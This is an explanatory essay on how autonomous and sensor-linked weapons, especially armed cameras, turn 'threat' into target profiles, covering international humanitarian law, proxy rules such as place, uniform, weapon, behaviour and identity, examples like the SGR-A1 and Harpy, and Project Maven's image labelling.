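# Defining a threat for an armed camera: target profiles and the image of the armed soldier

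## Threat, lawful target and target profile

An armed camera is a camera linked to a weapon, with software that reads the image and then aims or fires the weapon, or prompts a person to fire it. Somebody has to define "threat" as conditions the software can test in an image, such as the outline of a person together with the outline of a rifle. Armed forces have already used weapons that pick their own targets, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and usually where no civilians are present and an operator is watching, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Picking targets is harder for a camera trained on people in a street.

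A camera and a gun are mounted on a wall at the end of such a street, and a man comes round the corner carrying something long. In everyday speech, calling him a "threat" could mean that he is dangerous, that soldiers may lawfully attack him, or that his image matches the conditions stored in the software. Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

Judging whether a person on camera is dangerous means predicting what he will do. That depends on what he is carrying and what he intends to do with it, and sensors cannot measure intentions. Whether soldiers may lawfully attack him depends on who he is and what he is doing at that moment, which is only loosely related to how dangerous he is. An enemy soldier carrying a ladder back to his barracks endangers nobody at that moment, but the other side may still lawfully shoot him. A drunk man on his way to beat up his neighbour is dangerous,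 but dealing with him is a job for the police. The software can determine by itself only whether the patterns of light in the image match the stored conditions.

### From sensor to shot

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, described the mechanism in the discussion paper *Target Profiles* (2019). A sensor produces data about the surroundings, and some form of analysis compares the data with stored conditions. If the data meet those conditions, the weapon applies force at that time and place, without anyone looking at the data first. The camera on the wall supplies a stream of images, and the software searches each one for a person with a long gun. If the match is strong enough, the system turns its own gun and fires.

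Moyes contrasts this with older ways of aiming. An artillery officer picks a place and a time, having judged that the enemy will be there. The officer who switches on the gun on the wall instead picks a kind of thing to fire at, and where and when the gun fires depends on who walks past. In the ICRC's reading, the attack begins when the gun is switched on, so the commander must judge beforehand whether every shot that could follow would be lawful, no matter who triggers it, when, or where within the gun's range.

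The ICRC's current definition of an autonomous weapon system follows the same sequence. After a person activates it, the weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, in response to sensor data and on the basis of a "generalized" target profile, which describes a type of target rather than an individual one. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it includes landmines. It excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen.

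Armed cameras differ in what they leave for a person to do. In a fully autonomous version, a match fires the gun. In a supervised version, a match fires the gun unless an operator intervenes. The US Defense Department counts the supervised version as autonomous too. Its definition, quoted in full in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), expressly covers systems that an operator can override. In an advisory version, a match draws a box on a screen or sounds an alarm, and a soldier decides whether to shoot. Soldiers call such software a decision-support system, and the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes it. If the operator looks away for a few seconds, a supervised gun will still fire on a match, while an advisory system will not.

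These labels can mislead when applied to a whole machine. Lundgren and Wood recommend judging autonomy function by function, and they borrow a military breakdown of an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. They think a machine that tracks a man whom a human has already identified raises far fewer worries than one that finds the man itself and hands him over to a human. An armed camera applies its definition of a threat at the finding stage, so even an advisory camera that never fires can determine which passers-by a nervous soldier looks at. Moyes's term "target profile" strictly covers only the conditions for applying force. In an advisory system the same conditions produce a prompt, with the same mistakes, which the soldier may or may not catch.

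Choosing a target profile is not the same as choosing a target. An officer who selects "person with a long gun" from a menu has not selected any particular person who fits that description. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a UN expert group's provisional draft, a system can still count as a lethal autonomous weapon when a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

### What a landmine can and cannot tell apart

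A target profile is the set of conditions under which a system applies force. The intended target set is the people or things that its designers and users mean it to strike. Article 36's paper illustrates the difference between the two with one of the simplest autonomous weapons.

In a common type of anti-personnel mine, the sensor is a pressure plate, the analysis is the compression of a spring, and the force is an explosion. The target profile is roughly "weight greater than 10 kg", though the threshold varies by model. Armies lay these mines against enemy soldiers, but nothing in the mechanism corresponds to "enemy" or "soldier", and a toddler or a goat also weighs more than 10 kg. An anti-vehicle mine has a similar mechanism with a threshold of about 150 kg. Far fewer things fit that profile, and a person on foot normally does not, but a tractor or an ambulance does.

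No weight threshold would let an anti-personnel mine separate soldiers from civilians, because their weights overlap almost completely. A mine set to 40 kg would spare small children and most dogs and still go off under nearly every soldier. A mine set to 90 kg would miss a great many soldiers and still kill a heavy farmer. A more precise spring would not help, because it would only apply the same threshold more exactly.

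Diplomats have argued about target profiles for decades, though they have rarely used the term. They disputed anti-vehicle mines with very sensitive fuzes, or with devices that explode when somebody handles the mine, because the target profiles of these mines were too similar to that of an anti-personnel mine. Moyes takes this as a sign that law can regulate the target profile itself, whatever the weapon looks like.

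A camera can detect far more than the pressure spring in a landmine can. It can use shape, colour and movement to distinguish a man from a goat. But allegiance and intention have no fixed appearance, so the designer must use a proxy, a feature that the camera can detect in place of the one that matters. Carrying a long gun serves as a proxy for being a fighter, much as weight served as a proxy for being a soldier in the landmine's design. The weapon, as Moyes puts it, "simply attacks the source of certain patterns of sensor data".

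The spring is better in one respect, because anybody can say what will set it off. Image software built by machine learning derives its own features from example pictures, so people may be unable to say which features trigger a match. Moyes warns that the objects that trigger it by mistake may look nothing like the intended target to a person. A commander then has trouble working out what falls inside the profile.

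### Two overlapping sets

When something meets the target profile and the users mean to hit it, the weapon does what they wanted. A false positive meets the profile but is not something the users mean to hit, such as a farmer who steps on a mine or a shopkeeper who carries a shotgun in front of the camera. A false negative is something they mean to hit that does not meet the profile, such as a fighter with a pistol under his coat.

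For some weapons, the target profile matches little besides the intended targets. Moyes's example is a system programmed with the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects in the sea will match. Such a narrow profile misses a real target whose signal differs slightly from the programmed one. Cruder profiles match more of the intended targets but also more of everything else, so their users have to control the surroundings more strictly.

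The surroundings can matter as much as the target profile. Moyes imagines a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles and uses a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If there are *m* military and *c* civilian vehicles in the area, all equally likely to trigger the weapon, the chance that a single shot hits a military one is *m*/(*m* + *c*). The same weapon is then certain to hit an armoured vehicle if five of them are alone on a plain, but has a one in ten chance if those five are among 45 cars. Moyes finds it "wholly unsatisfactory" for the commander to plead afterwards that nobody told him the profile included civilian engines.

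The diagram takes the users' intention as its standard, which is a weakness because users can intend to attack people who are not lawful targets. Moyes recalls the suggestion, in American assessments of drone strikes, that analysts could presume "military-age" men among the dead to be combatants. A profile that picked out adult men would closely match such an intention. The circles would line up, but the attacks would still be unlawful, so the intended target set also needs checking against the law.

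### Whom the law allows soldiers to attack

The basic rule, distinction, requires the parties to an armed conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians at all times and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, meaning objects whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, including uniformed cooks but not medical or religious personnel. Civilians are, roughly, everybody else, though fighters in armed groups that belong to no state are harder to classify.

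Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A specific act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three conditions in the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). The act must be likely to harm the other side's military operations, or to kill or injure people whom the law protects or destroy their property. It must cause that harm directly, in one step, for instance as what Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* calls an integral part of a particular combat operation. It must also have a belligerent nexus, meaning that the person acts in support of one side and against the other.

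That last condition is the hardest for a camera to judge. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he steals them to sell for himself, but if he steals them for the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he does it. The two thefts could look the same on video. When a person's status is in doubt, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions presumes that he is a civilian.

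Combatants also become protected, and are no longer lawful targets, when they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. The ICRC defines this as being in the enemy's power, clearly expressing an intention to surrender, or being unable to defend oneself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, provided that the combatant commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The change can take seconds, and there is no agreed gesture for surrender. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC points out in its position paper that a soldier laying down his rifle to raise his hands and one about to shoulder his rifle and fire may produce similar sensor data.

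The man at the corner could be any of the following. The last column applies the profile "person carrying a long gun" literally.

| Who he is | Dangerous at this moment? | Lawful target? | Fits the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier with his rifle raised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enemy soldier, unarmed, carrying a ladder | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Shopkeeper with a shotgun, looking out for looters | To looters | No | Yes |
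| Civilian with a radio, directing mortar fire | Yes | Yes, while he does it | No |
| Enemy soldier collapsing from his wounds, rifle still on its sling | No | No | Yes |
| Plumber with a length of pipe | No | No | No |

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A profile of the targeted man contains no information about the people around him, such as a family walking behind him.

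The ICRC therefore concludes that it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The argument is strongest where lawfulness depends on motive, as with the thief, and weaker for uniformed soldiers in an area that civilians have left. Article 36 favours a ban but accepts in its paper that existing rules might permit such weapons there. The wounded and the surrendering would still be at risk. Lundgren and Wood, who take no side on whether these weapons are permissible, write that machines identify vehicles and equipment more reliably than they assess people and their combatant status. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed prohibiting target profiles that represent persons. In November states gave themselves two years to draw up an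 instrument on autonomous weapons but left its legal force undecided.

### Specification error and recognition error

The gun may fire at both the shopkeeper and the plumber, for unrelated reasons. The shopkeeper fits the target profile, but the profile poorly describes the people its users meant to target. This mismatch between the target profile and the intended target set is a specification error, and it remains even if the software recognises everything perfectly. The plumber does not fit the profile, and the gun fires at him only if the software mistakes his pipe for a rifle. That is a recognition error, which occurs when the software reports what the profile describes where it is absent, or fails to detect it where it is present.

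The ICRC also separates the two, though under other names. It says the performance of an autonomous weapon depends on whether the target profile fulfils the legal definition of a military objective, and separately on the accuracy of the sensor, the reliability of the software and trigger, and the accuracy of the strike. Engineers can perfect the sensor, software, trigger and strike without changing the profile. The same is true of the mine. If its spring is corroded and gives way only at 60 kg, it has a recognition fault, which happens to spare a child who steps on it. Replacing the spring corrects the fault, and the mine would then kill the child.

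Some invented figures illustrate the separation. Suppose 1,000 people pass the camera in a week. Ten are fighters, six of whom carry rifles openly. Twelve of the 990 civilians also carry long guns, because they are guards, shopkeepers or hunters. Software that recognised every visible long gun without error would report 18 matches. Twelve of those would be civilians, and the software would miss the four fighters who were not openly carrying rifles.

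If the software misses one long gun in ten and wrongly detects a gun on one in every hundred unarmed people, it will match about five fighters, eleven armed civilians and ten unarmed ones. Better lenses and more training pictures could in principle prevent the ten false matches, but they would not protect the armed civilians. The number of armed civilians matched would rise from eleven to twelve, because the improved software would no longer miss any guns.

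Conversely, removing the specification error would leave detection errors. If every fighter wore a badge that no civilian ever wore, and the profile was the badge, there would be no specification error. With the same error rates as before, the software would find nine of the ten fighters, but it would also wrongly detect a badge on about ten civilians and match them to the profile.

A trial that tests the software on pictures of people with and without long guns, and counts how often it correctly reports whether a gun is present, measures only one of the two errors, recognition error. Such a trial would count the twelve armed civilians as correct answers.

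## Five ways to define a threat for a camera

The size of the specification error depends largely on which proxy the designer chooses. A designer can program an armed camera to select people by where they are, what they look like, what they carry, how they behave or who they are. Working systems often combine these proxies, but each relies on its own assumption and fails when that assumption is false.

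### Place

The crudest rule is to treat every person inside a marked area as a target. It works if only enemies can get in. The software then only has to tell humans from animals such as deer.

The South Korean company Samsung Techwin built a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, to guard the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea. Its engineers programmed it to identify any human in the DMZ as an enemy. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) quotes one of them, Myung Ho Yoo: "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes the gun's low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software that can spot a person two miles away by day. The gun can call out a warning, recognise a gesture of surrender, and hit someone up to 800 metres away with a light machine gun.

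Velez-Green thinks the rule is reasonable there because the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it and most refugees from the North leave through China. Brehm points out that people do occasionally cross. North Korean defectors have walked across, and a South Korean civilian did so once. The rule treats a defector who comes to surrender the same as a raider. It also misses any enemy who shoots across the line from outside.

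Press accounts and a report for the US Office of Naval Research described the SGR-A1 as able to fire on its own. Samsung denied it, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Human Rights Watch (2012) described a gun that fires if a human grants the command. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, found that the gun could reportedly only alert an operator, and that each one needed at least two people to run it. Velez-Green leans towards the view that the gun could fire on its own, partly because Yoo once remarked that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot, which he takes to imply that the robot could make it. One word is weak evidence for this, and he accepts that the conflicting reports leave the matter open.

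Reports also conflict about where the gun has been used. Velez-Green repeats accounts of a test in the DMZ in 2010 and of several units in operation later. SIPRI infers that South Korea never fielded it there, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone. It also writes that the army tried the gun out in Afghanistan and Iraq before retiring it. A gun just south of the zone could cover part of it, which may explain some of the disagreement.

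Neither dispute changes the definition of a threat. The SGR-A1 detects people mainly by heat and movement, so in SIPRI's assessment it cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. A person in the command post may notice the difference, if the post is staffed and the picture is good enough.

Israel's Sentry Tech, a set of remotely controlled machine guns along the Gaza fence, attracted similar claims. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) began by announcing sensors that "would shoot anything" entering a 60-kilometre stretch of border, then added that a remote operator could authorise the shot. According to Brehm, the operator pulls the trigger, and can fire at something the sensors have found only after checking it through the weapon's own camera. One press report she cites described a system with no human in it, but only as the designers' goal. Ynet's *IDF deploys new anti-terror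 system around Gaza* (2008) described a camera and machine gun on the fence, which soldiers in an operations room fired by pushing a button, but did not name the model.

At the Gaza fence, a person's position gave soldiers a reason to look at him, and the soldiers judged for themselves whether he was a threat. Emily Harris (2016), reporting for NPR, heard a soldier there call a man a "Hamasnik", a member of Hamas, on the soldier's own judgement. A commander also showed her where eight Hamas fighters had come out of a tunnel in 2014. A rule about people crossing the fence on the surface would have missed them.

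In an inhabited street the rule's assumption is false, because people live inside the line. Brehm describes a similar problem on farmland, in the "no-go areas" on the Gaza side of the border fence. Israeli soldiers were allegedly allowed to fire at anybody who entered these areas, but the areas themselves were not fenced or clearly marked. Land within 1,500 metres of the border fence, which the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem considered dangerous to enter, made up about 35% of the Gaza Strip's farmland.

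Marking the line better may not be enough. Turkish security forces laid mines around their station, fenced the area, put up warning signs and told the nearby villagers. A boy called Erkan Erol followed his sheep into the minefield and lost a leg. The European Court of Human Rights found the precautions "clearly insufficient", especially since the minefield lay on the village's grazing land. Brehm concludes from the case that whoever uses a weapon with such a broad profile must effectively keep out everyone who fits it and may not lawfully be killed, which in a street would mean emptying the houses.

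Soldiers in Gaza have recently applied a place rule themselves. Since the ceasefire of October 2025, a "yellow line" has separated the area Israeli troops hold from the rest of the territory. In Ynet's *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*, from June 2026, an officer recalls briefings that any adult who crossed was subject to "shoot to kill". He and others said that after troops shot a Palestinian on crutches and killed two aid truck drivers, commanders replaced this order with an arrest procedure that ends, at most, with shots to the legs. The army denies that its rules changed. The officers acknowledged that people approach or cross the line every day and that not all of them are fighters. The order the officer recalls amounts to a target profile with two conditions that a camera could test, "adult" and "across the line".

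The line has also moved. The Times of Israel's *IDF completes Yellow Line barrier in south Gaza* reports that the army has pushed it several hundred metres towards the coast, shrinking the area where some two million people live. A family living on the permitted side could therefore have ended up on the other side without moving.

Article 36, in a policy note on targeting people, objects to clearing an area so that a weapon can work there. Anyone found inside may then be expected to prove that he is not a target, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. The objection has less force in the DMZ, which was fortified long before the gun was installed, than in a town that an army empties for its cameras.

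### Appearance

Under a rule based on appearance, the camera reacts to people who look like enemy soldiers. If the rule uses a uniform as a proxy for being an enemy soldier, the designer is assuming that the enemy wears it and nobody else does.

DoDAAM, another South Korean company, was reportedly working on such a rule for its sentry gun, the Super aEgis II. The gun could already detect a human-sized target three kilometres away in daylight. SIPRI reports plans for a software update that would distinguish friend from foe by features of the uniform, which would have narrowed the profile from any human body to one dressed in a particular way.

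DoDAAM originally designed the gun to detect, warn and shoot without an operator, but prospective customers worried about mistakes and wanted safeguards. The company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire and then give the order to shoot. DoDAAM said all its users had chosen that mode. They reportedly included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which used the gun to protect air bases, where it is easier to keep strangers out than on a street.

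A camera that recognised uniforms perfectly would still flag army medics, the wounded, and soldiers trying to surrender as threats. It might also flag a teenager in an army-surplus jacket, or the user's own troops if both sides wear similar camouflage, and it would miss any fighter in civilian clothes.

Outside combat, even a genuine enemy uniform is not enough to justify lethal force. Brehm cites a European Court case about a Cypriot border guard who crossed the ceasefire line in Cyprus to greet his Turkish counterpart. She reads it as showing that an "enemy" uniform does not excuse the authorities from deciding whether lethal force is absolutely necessary in the particular case. Soldiers in battle have more latitude. A definition of a threat that relies on uniforms could therefore be acceptable for a gun on that line during a war but unlawful after the war ends.

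Build is a much worse proxy than uniform for whether someone is a fighter. A designer who uses the outline of a grown man assumes that fighters are men of fighting age, which is often true, and that men of fighting age are fighters, which is far from true in most cities. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the US Defense Department's own law of war manual rejects being a man of fighting age as a sufficient basis for attack. The rule also misses women and boys who fight. Article 36 adds that distinctions based on things people cannot easily change, such as their sex, are especially hard to justify, and contrasts them with the wearing of insignia. A man of thirty cannot stop matching a profile based on age and sex the way a soldier can stop matching one based on uniform by taking off his jacket. Pictures of past enemies can also build a stereotype into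 such a rule.

### Object carried

The third rule is to treat anyone carrying a weapon as a threat. It relies on fighters carrying their weapons where the camera can see them and on everybody else being unarmed.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military technology, tested the recognition half of this rule with a small drone of a kind sold on Amazon. *The New York Times* reported on the trials in 2016, and Grebey summarised the footage in *Video from Military Drone Shows It Can Identify Armed People*. DARPA flew the drone over a training ground with a fake mosque at Camp Edwards in Massachusetts. The software followed moving vehicles, found men hiding in shadow and marked which people were armed. It distinguished a man holding a gun from a man about to take a photograph, but once mistook the mosque's minaret for an armed man.

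The drone carried no weapon, and people told it where to look. Christopher Orlowski, the Army major who managed the programme, compared it to having another head in the fight.

The minaret is a plain recognition error. Grebey's description of the photographer reveals a less obvious mistake. Grebey writes that the photographer "was deemed a civilian", but the software had found only a man without a gun. He might have been a journalist or someone photographing positions for a mortar crew, and he would have looked the same to the camera. The man with the gun could likewise have been a guard outside a bank.

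Software has become much better at recognising objects since then, but deciding whether a person with a gun may be attacked is no easier than it was in 2016. Armed forces have mostly used the software to advise people. Sari describes Project Maven, an American programme that uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts. He also describes the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, which announced in 2019 that the bomb could learn what a type of target looks like before a strike.

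Some other objects are better signs of a threat than guns are. The Super aEgis II could reportedly sense explosives under a person's outer clothing, and very few people have an innocent reason to wear explosives. But a rule based on explosives would miss everyone who fights with other weapons, and it would not distinguish a volunteer from someone forced to wear an explosive vest.

Article 36 argues that detecting a firearm would not make somebody a valid target even if the software also took into account the person's clothing, gestures, height and location. This seems right for a city, where guards and police officers carry guns, dress alike and stand near the places that soldiers protect. On an open front between two uniformed armies, the combination of a rifle, an enemy uniform and a position in the enemy's trench would identify soldiers fairly well. But some of those soldiers would be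 wounded or surrendering, and checking for more visible features would not reliably exclude them. Each added condition would also cause the software to miss more real fighters, because a fighter would have to meet every condition to be identified.

### Behaviour

A camera can also react to what people do, such as walking fast towards a post, aiming a weapon or ignoring a warning. The designer assumes that attackers do these things and that innocent people do not, or would stop if told to.

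Aiming is the strongest of these signs, but it comes late, because an attacker looks like anyone else until he raises his rifle. Approach comes earlier but is much weaker evidence, because many people on a street are approaching something. Soldiers at checkpoints therefore issue warnings and treat a failure to obey as evidence of hostility.

The Sociable's *Pentagon wants autonomous surveillance vehicles that can distinguish friend from foe* recounts two cases from leaked American military logs. In Fallujah in March 2004, soldiers examining a roadside bomb saw a man cycling quickly towards them with something in his basket. He did not slow down when they warned him, and they shot him dead. The basket contained no explosives. In June 2005, a car carrying eleven civilians drove at the Hurricane Point checkpoint in Iraq, ignored hand signals and accelerated after warning shots. The soldiers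 fired at the grille to stop the car and then at the driver, killing seven people, two of them children. The family had put the children on the floor, and the shots at the grille seem to have travelled through the car at that height.

The guards appear to have followed the procedure, which gave them less than fifteen seconds to decide. Nobody recorded why the driver accelerated, but some people frightened by gunfire try to flee. A warning is useful as a test only if innocent people understand it and react calmly. It will wrongly flag someone who is deaf, does not speak the soldiers' language or has bad brakes, and it will miss an attacker who walks up slowly with his hands in view.

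DARPA described this problem when it launched an early research effort called Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality, or NEED. It observed that under the existing procedure, each act of non-compliance brings a more aggressive response. Even a shouted greeting can change how local people behave and cause more false alarms. Watching without engaging avoids this, but often can't show whether someone is a threat. A person waiting for a bus and one studying a military base for an attack may both stand still for twenty minutes and look across the road. DARPA considered human inference, despite its biases, still the most reliable method available.

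NEED proposed doing something harmless and watching the reaction. Researchers were to compile a library of small actions, called engagements, that a drone or ground robot could carry out to test a specific guess about a person. For example, a robot might block somebody's view of the base, which would give the scout a reason to move but matter little to the bus passenger.

Suppose that one in every thousand people at the bus stop is a scout, and the robot prompts them to react by blocking their view. Nine out of ten scouts step sideways to see past it, but so does one in ten of the others, because the bus is due. Out of a thousand people, about a hundred innocent ones will move, and usually the scout will too. A person who moves therefore has about a one in 112 chance of being the scout, which is about nine times the starting chance but still far too low to justify shooting.

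A reaction to each further prompt of the same quality would multiply the odds by nine again. Three reactions in a row would raise the chance to about 42%, but only if they were independent. They probably would not be, since a nosy or nervous passenger is likely to react every time. A scout who had heard about the method could also learn to stand still.

NEED was a call for research ideas, so it offered a hypothesis about prompts but no evidence that they work. DARPA's related programme, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy, also combined drones, spoken warnings and measurements of people's responses, and sent the findings to a human supervisor. Both aimed to help soldiers decide whom to worry about, which is a sensible use for evidence of this strength. Neither supports a rule for firing when someone reacts in the wrong way.

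Behaviour can also exclude someone from a target profile. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, and Human Rights Watch shows it being tested on a man playing a surrendering soldier. But a man with a broken arm cannot make that gesture, and a frightened man may run instead. The system would need to treat both as protected without a surrender gesture to detect.

### Identity

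An identity rule limits the camera to named people, whom the software recognises by comparing faces with stored pictures. It depends on somebody having listed the right people, and on those people still being lawful targets when they appear.

Brehm mentions a case from Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, in which this might work. Police set a gun to recognize a hostage-taker's face and fire when he shows himself for a fraction of a second, too briefly for a human sniper to react. She doesn't rule out that human rights law might allow this, because the gun works within very narrow limits of time and place and people supervise it constantly. The police in the example also know who the man is, that he is threatening hostages and roughly which window he will appear at, so the software only has to time the shot.

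If a camera in a busy street compares 5,000 passers-by a day with a watch list of 20 faces, it makes 100,000 comparisons a day. Even a low error rate of one false match in every 100,000 comparisons would produce about one false match a day. The people on the list might not walk past for months, and every match in that time would be a false one.

Even a correct match can select the wrong target, because a man's face stays the same when he leaves an armed group, is badly wounded or surrenders. Analysts may also have built the list from proxies. As Sari recounts, Israel's Habsora software, which suggests targets to analysts, reportedly checks whether a flagged phone number is at a particular address, but someone else may be holding the phone.

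The misses are more serious for a sentry. An identity rule misses every fighter whose name or face nobody has recorded, usually most of them, and may also miss anyone with a scarf over his mouth. Like the weapon Moyes imagined for hunting one particular ship, such a rule is no use to a guard who has to stop whoever turns up.

### The Harpy and the missing emission

All five rules depend on proxies, but some weapons don't need one. The Harpy, a flying munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, attacks air-defence radars. Its users program it to fly to an area and circle there, without knowing where any radar is. It detects radar emissions and compares each one with a stored library of hostile systems. When one matches, the Harpy dives on the source and destroys it. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack.

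In Sari's analysis, the people who launch the Harpy have already decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the weapon finds them by sensing their emissions, the feature that defines the category. He contrasts this with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, which compares camera images with learned features. Those features only stand in for the ones that matter in law, so the weapon's reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. Any armed camera that looks for fighters has the same problem.

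The Harpy's case is slightly less clear-cut than Sari suggests. An emission identifies a type of radar but not who is operating it, so where both sides have bought the same model, the library entry is a proxy for "hostile" too. Still, an air-defence radar has to transmit to search the sky, and hardly anybody transmits an air-defence signal for any other reason. The weapon's designers could use a feature that the enemy cannot hide without giving up the use of the radar.

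Of the things people wear, a uniform comes closest to marking a lawful target. States issue uniforms partly so that others can tell soldiers from civilians. But a soldier in a borrowed tracksuit is still a lawful target, and a uniformed soldier who is unconscious is protected. A radar crew can end a Harpy's attack by switching off the radar, but an unconscious soldier has no similar way to stop an attack triggered by the uniform.

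Firing a weapon at soldiers is a better candidate, because it is itself an act of fighting and the muzzle flash is a physical signal, like a radar pulse. But a shopkeeper firing at looters makes the same flash. Limiting the profile to people who are shooting would also leave out the enemy soldier with the ladder, the civilian directing mortar fire by radio, and any attacker who has not yet fired. A sentry gun is supposed to act before an attacker fires, so its designers go back to proxies such as guns, uniforms and lines on the ground.

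## From a written definition to a trained label

Once designers have chosen a proxy, they have to build it into the device. In a landmine, they do this by choosing a spring. For most modern cameras, people collect thousands of example pictures and mark what is in them, and engineers adjust a program called an image classifier until its answers mostly agree with the marks. Nobody writes the condition down. The name attached to a picture is its class label. Engineers call the label they treat as correct the ground truth, even when it is somebody's guess.

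An army that wants its camera to recognise combatants starts with a legal term. Before the camera can classify anyone, officials, labelling firms and engineers must each decide what "combatant" means in practice, and hardly any of their decisions look like legal ones.

### Choosing the classes

A classifier can only assign labels from a list that someone wrote before the labelling began. That list had one entry in the demonstration that won the Pentagon's leaders over to Project Maven, the American drone-video programme. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that a colleague of the Marine colonel Drew Cukor paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever one specific object appeared.

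The project formally began in April 2017, and by July it had 38 classes. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor explains that these classes covered the kinds of things the department needed to detect, especially in the fight against Islamic State.

The department disclosed the number of classes but not their names. Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, asks what they were, and what distinguishes the "ISIS pickup truck" that one news report mentioned. A camera can show a pickup truck, and perhaps a machine gun bolted to the back, but not whose side the driver is on. The list may never have included "combatant" or anything close to it. Outsiders can't check, because the department withheld all 5,000 documents about Google's work on Maven, and Kraus notes that the project has been exempt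 from freedom-of-information requests for years.

Object detectors usually label things with everyday nouns. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson, who has written a history of Maven, recalls a demonstration in which software labelled objects in a James Bond chase through a market, such as "motorbike" and "basket". Those words describe what a thing looks like, unlike "combatant". If the software labels people only as "person", a human has to decide which of them are combatants. If the army insists on the two classes "combatant" and "civilian", somebody must assign every person in every picture to one of them, including the wounded soldier, the policeman and the man nobody can classify. A third class called "unclear" would help, provided that the gun does nothing when the software assigns that label.

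A list also suits the job it was made for. Experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a problem in which lives were not at stake, as Allen (2017) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Maven's founders chose the tedious work of analyzing drone footage, in which people counted cars on a screen and typed the totals into a spreadsheet. Counting a van as a pickup does little harm in that work. Allen points out that the same footage can also help to determine whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities. When somebody uses the software for that purpose, the van is still mislabeled in the training data.

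### Gathering and marking the pictures

People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training sets, according to Allen, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The team needed so many because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, or among many other trucks.

The pictures came from archived drone video of battlefields in the Middle East. Suchman quotes the project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, on cleaning up this footage to find "the juicy parts where there's activity". Selecting those parts makes sense if labellers are expensive, but it leaves out much of the footage that is hard to classify. Fighters spend most of the day eating, sleeping and walking about, like everyone else in the village. If the labelled pictures show fighters mainly when they are fighting, the classifier gets little training in telling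 them from their neighbours the rest of the time.

Some classes have few pictures to train on. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, said in 2017 that machine learning was much harder to apply to terrorism than to traffic because terrorism is so rare. Tanks were an easier class. Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models Americans brought to the war had not been adapted to snow or tanks, and engineers retrained them on the long column heading for Kyiv. Labellers could be nearly certain that the tanks in that column were Russian. They could not label pictures of people on the streets of an occupied city as reliably.

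To label an image, an annotator draws a box round an object and chooses a name from the list. Allen describes Maven's drone images as looking more or less like Google Earth, so the annotator sees a person from above with something that may be a rifle. He can't see whether the person belongs to an armed group. He can record only what is visible or what somebody has told him, for instance that the house belongs to a local commander. A "combatant" label based on such a report records the informant's opinion, and the finished data set need not show which labels came from the image and which from an informant.

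Labelling firms usually give annotators written instructions to keep them consistent. A firm might tell annotators to mark a person as armed if he holds a long object in both hands. Whoever writes that instruction sets the working definition of an armed person, which in this case would include a farmer holding a hoe. An annotator who emails to ask about hoes and the supervisor who answers are also amending the definition.

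Cukor regarded the labelling as "inherently governmental" work and had analysts and engineers prepare the data, though a company supplied labelling services on the department's networks. Contractors have since become more important. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes intelligence from maps and images, took over most of this work in 2023. NGA's *Contract Announcements* lists a one-year labelling contract awarded to the San Francisco company Scale AI in July 2024. The agency's next labelling contract, Sequoia, went to the start-up Enabled Intelligence and could be worth $708.3 million over seven years, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025).

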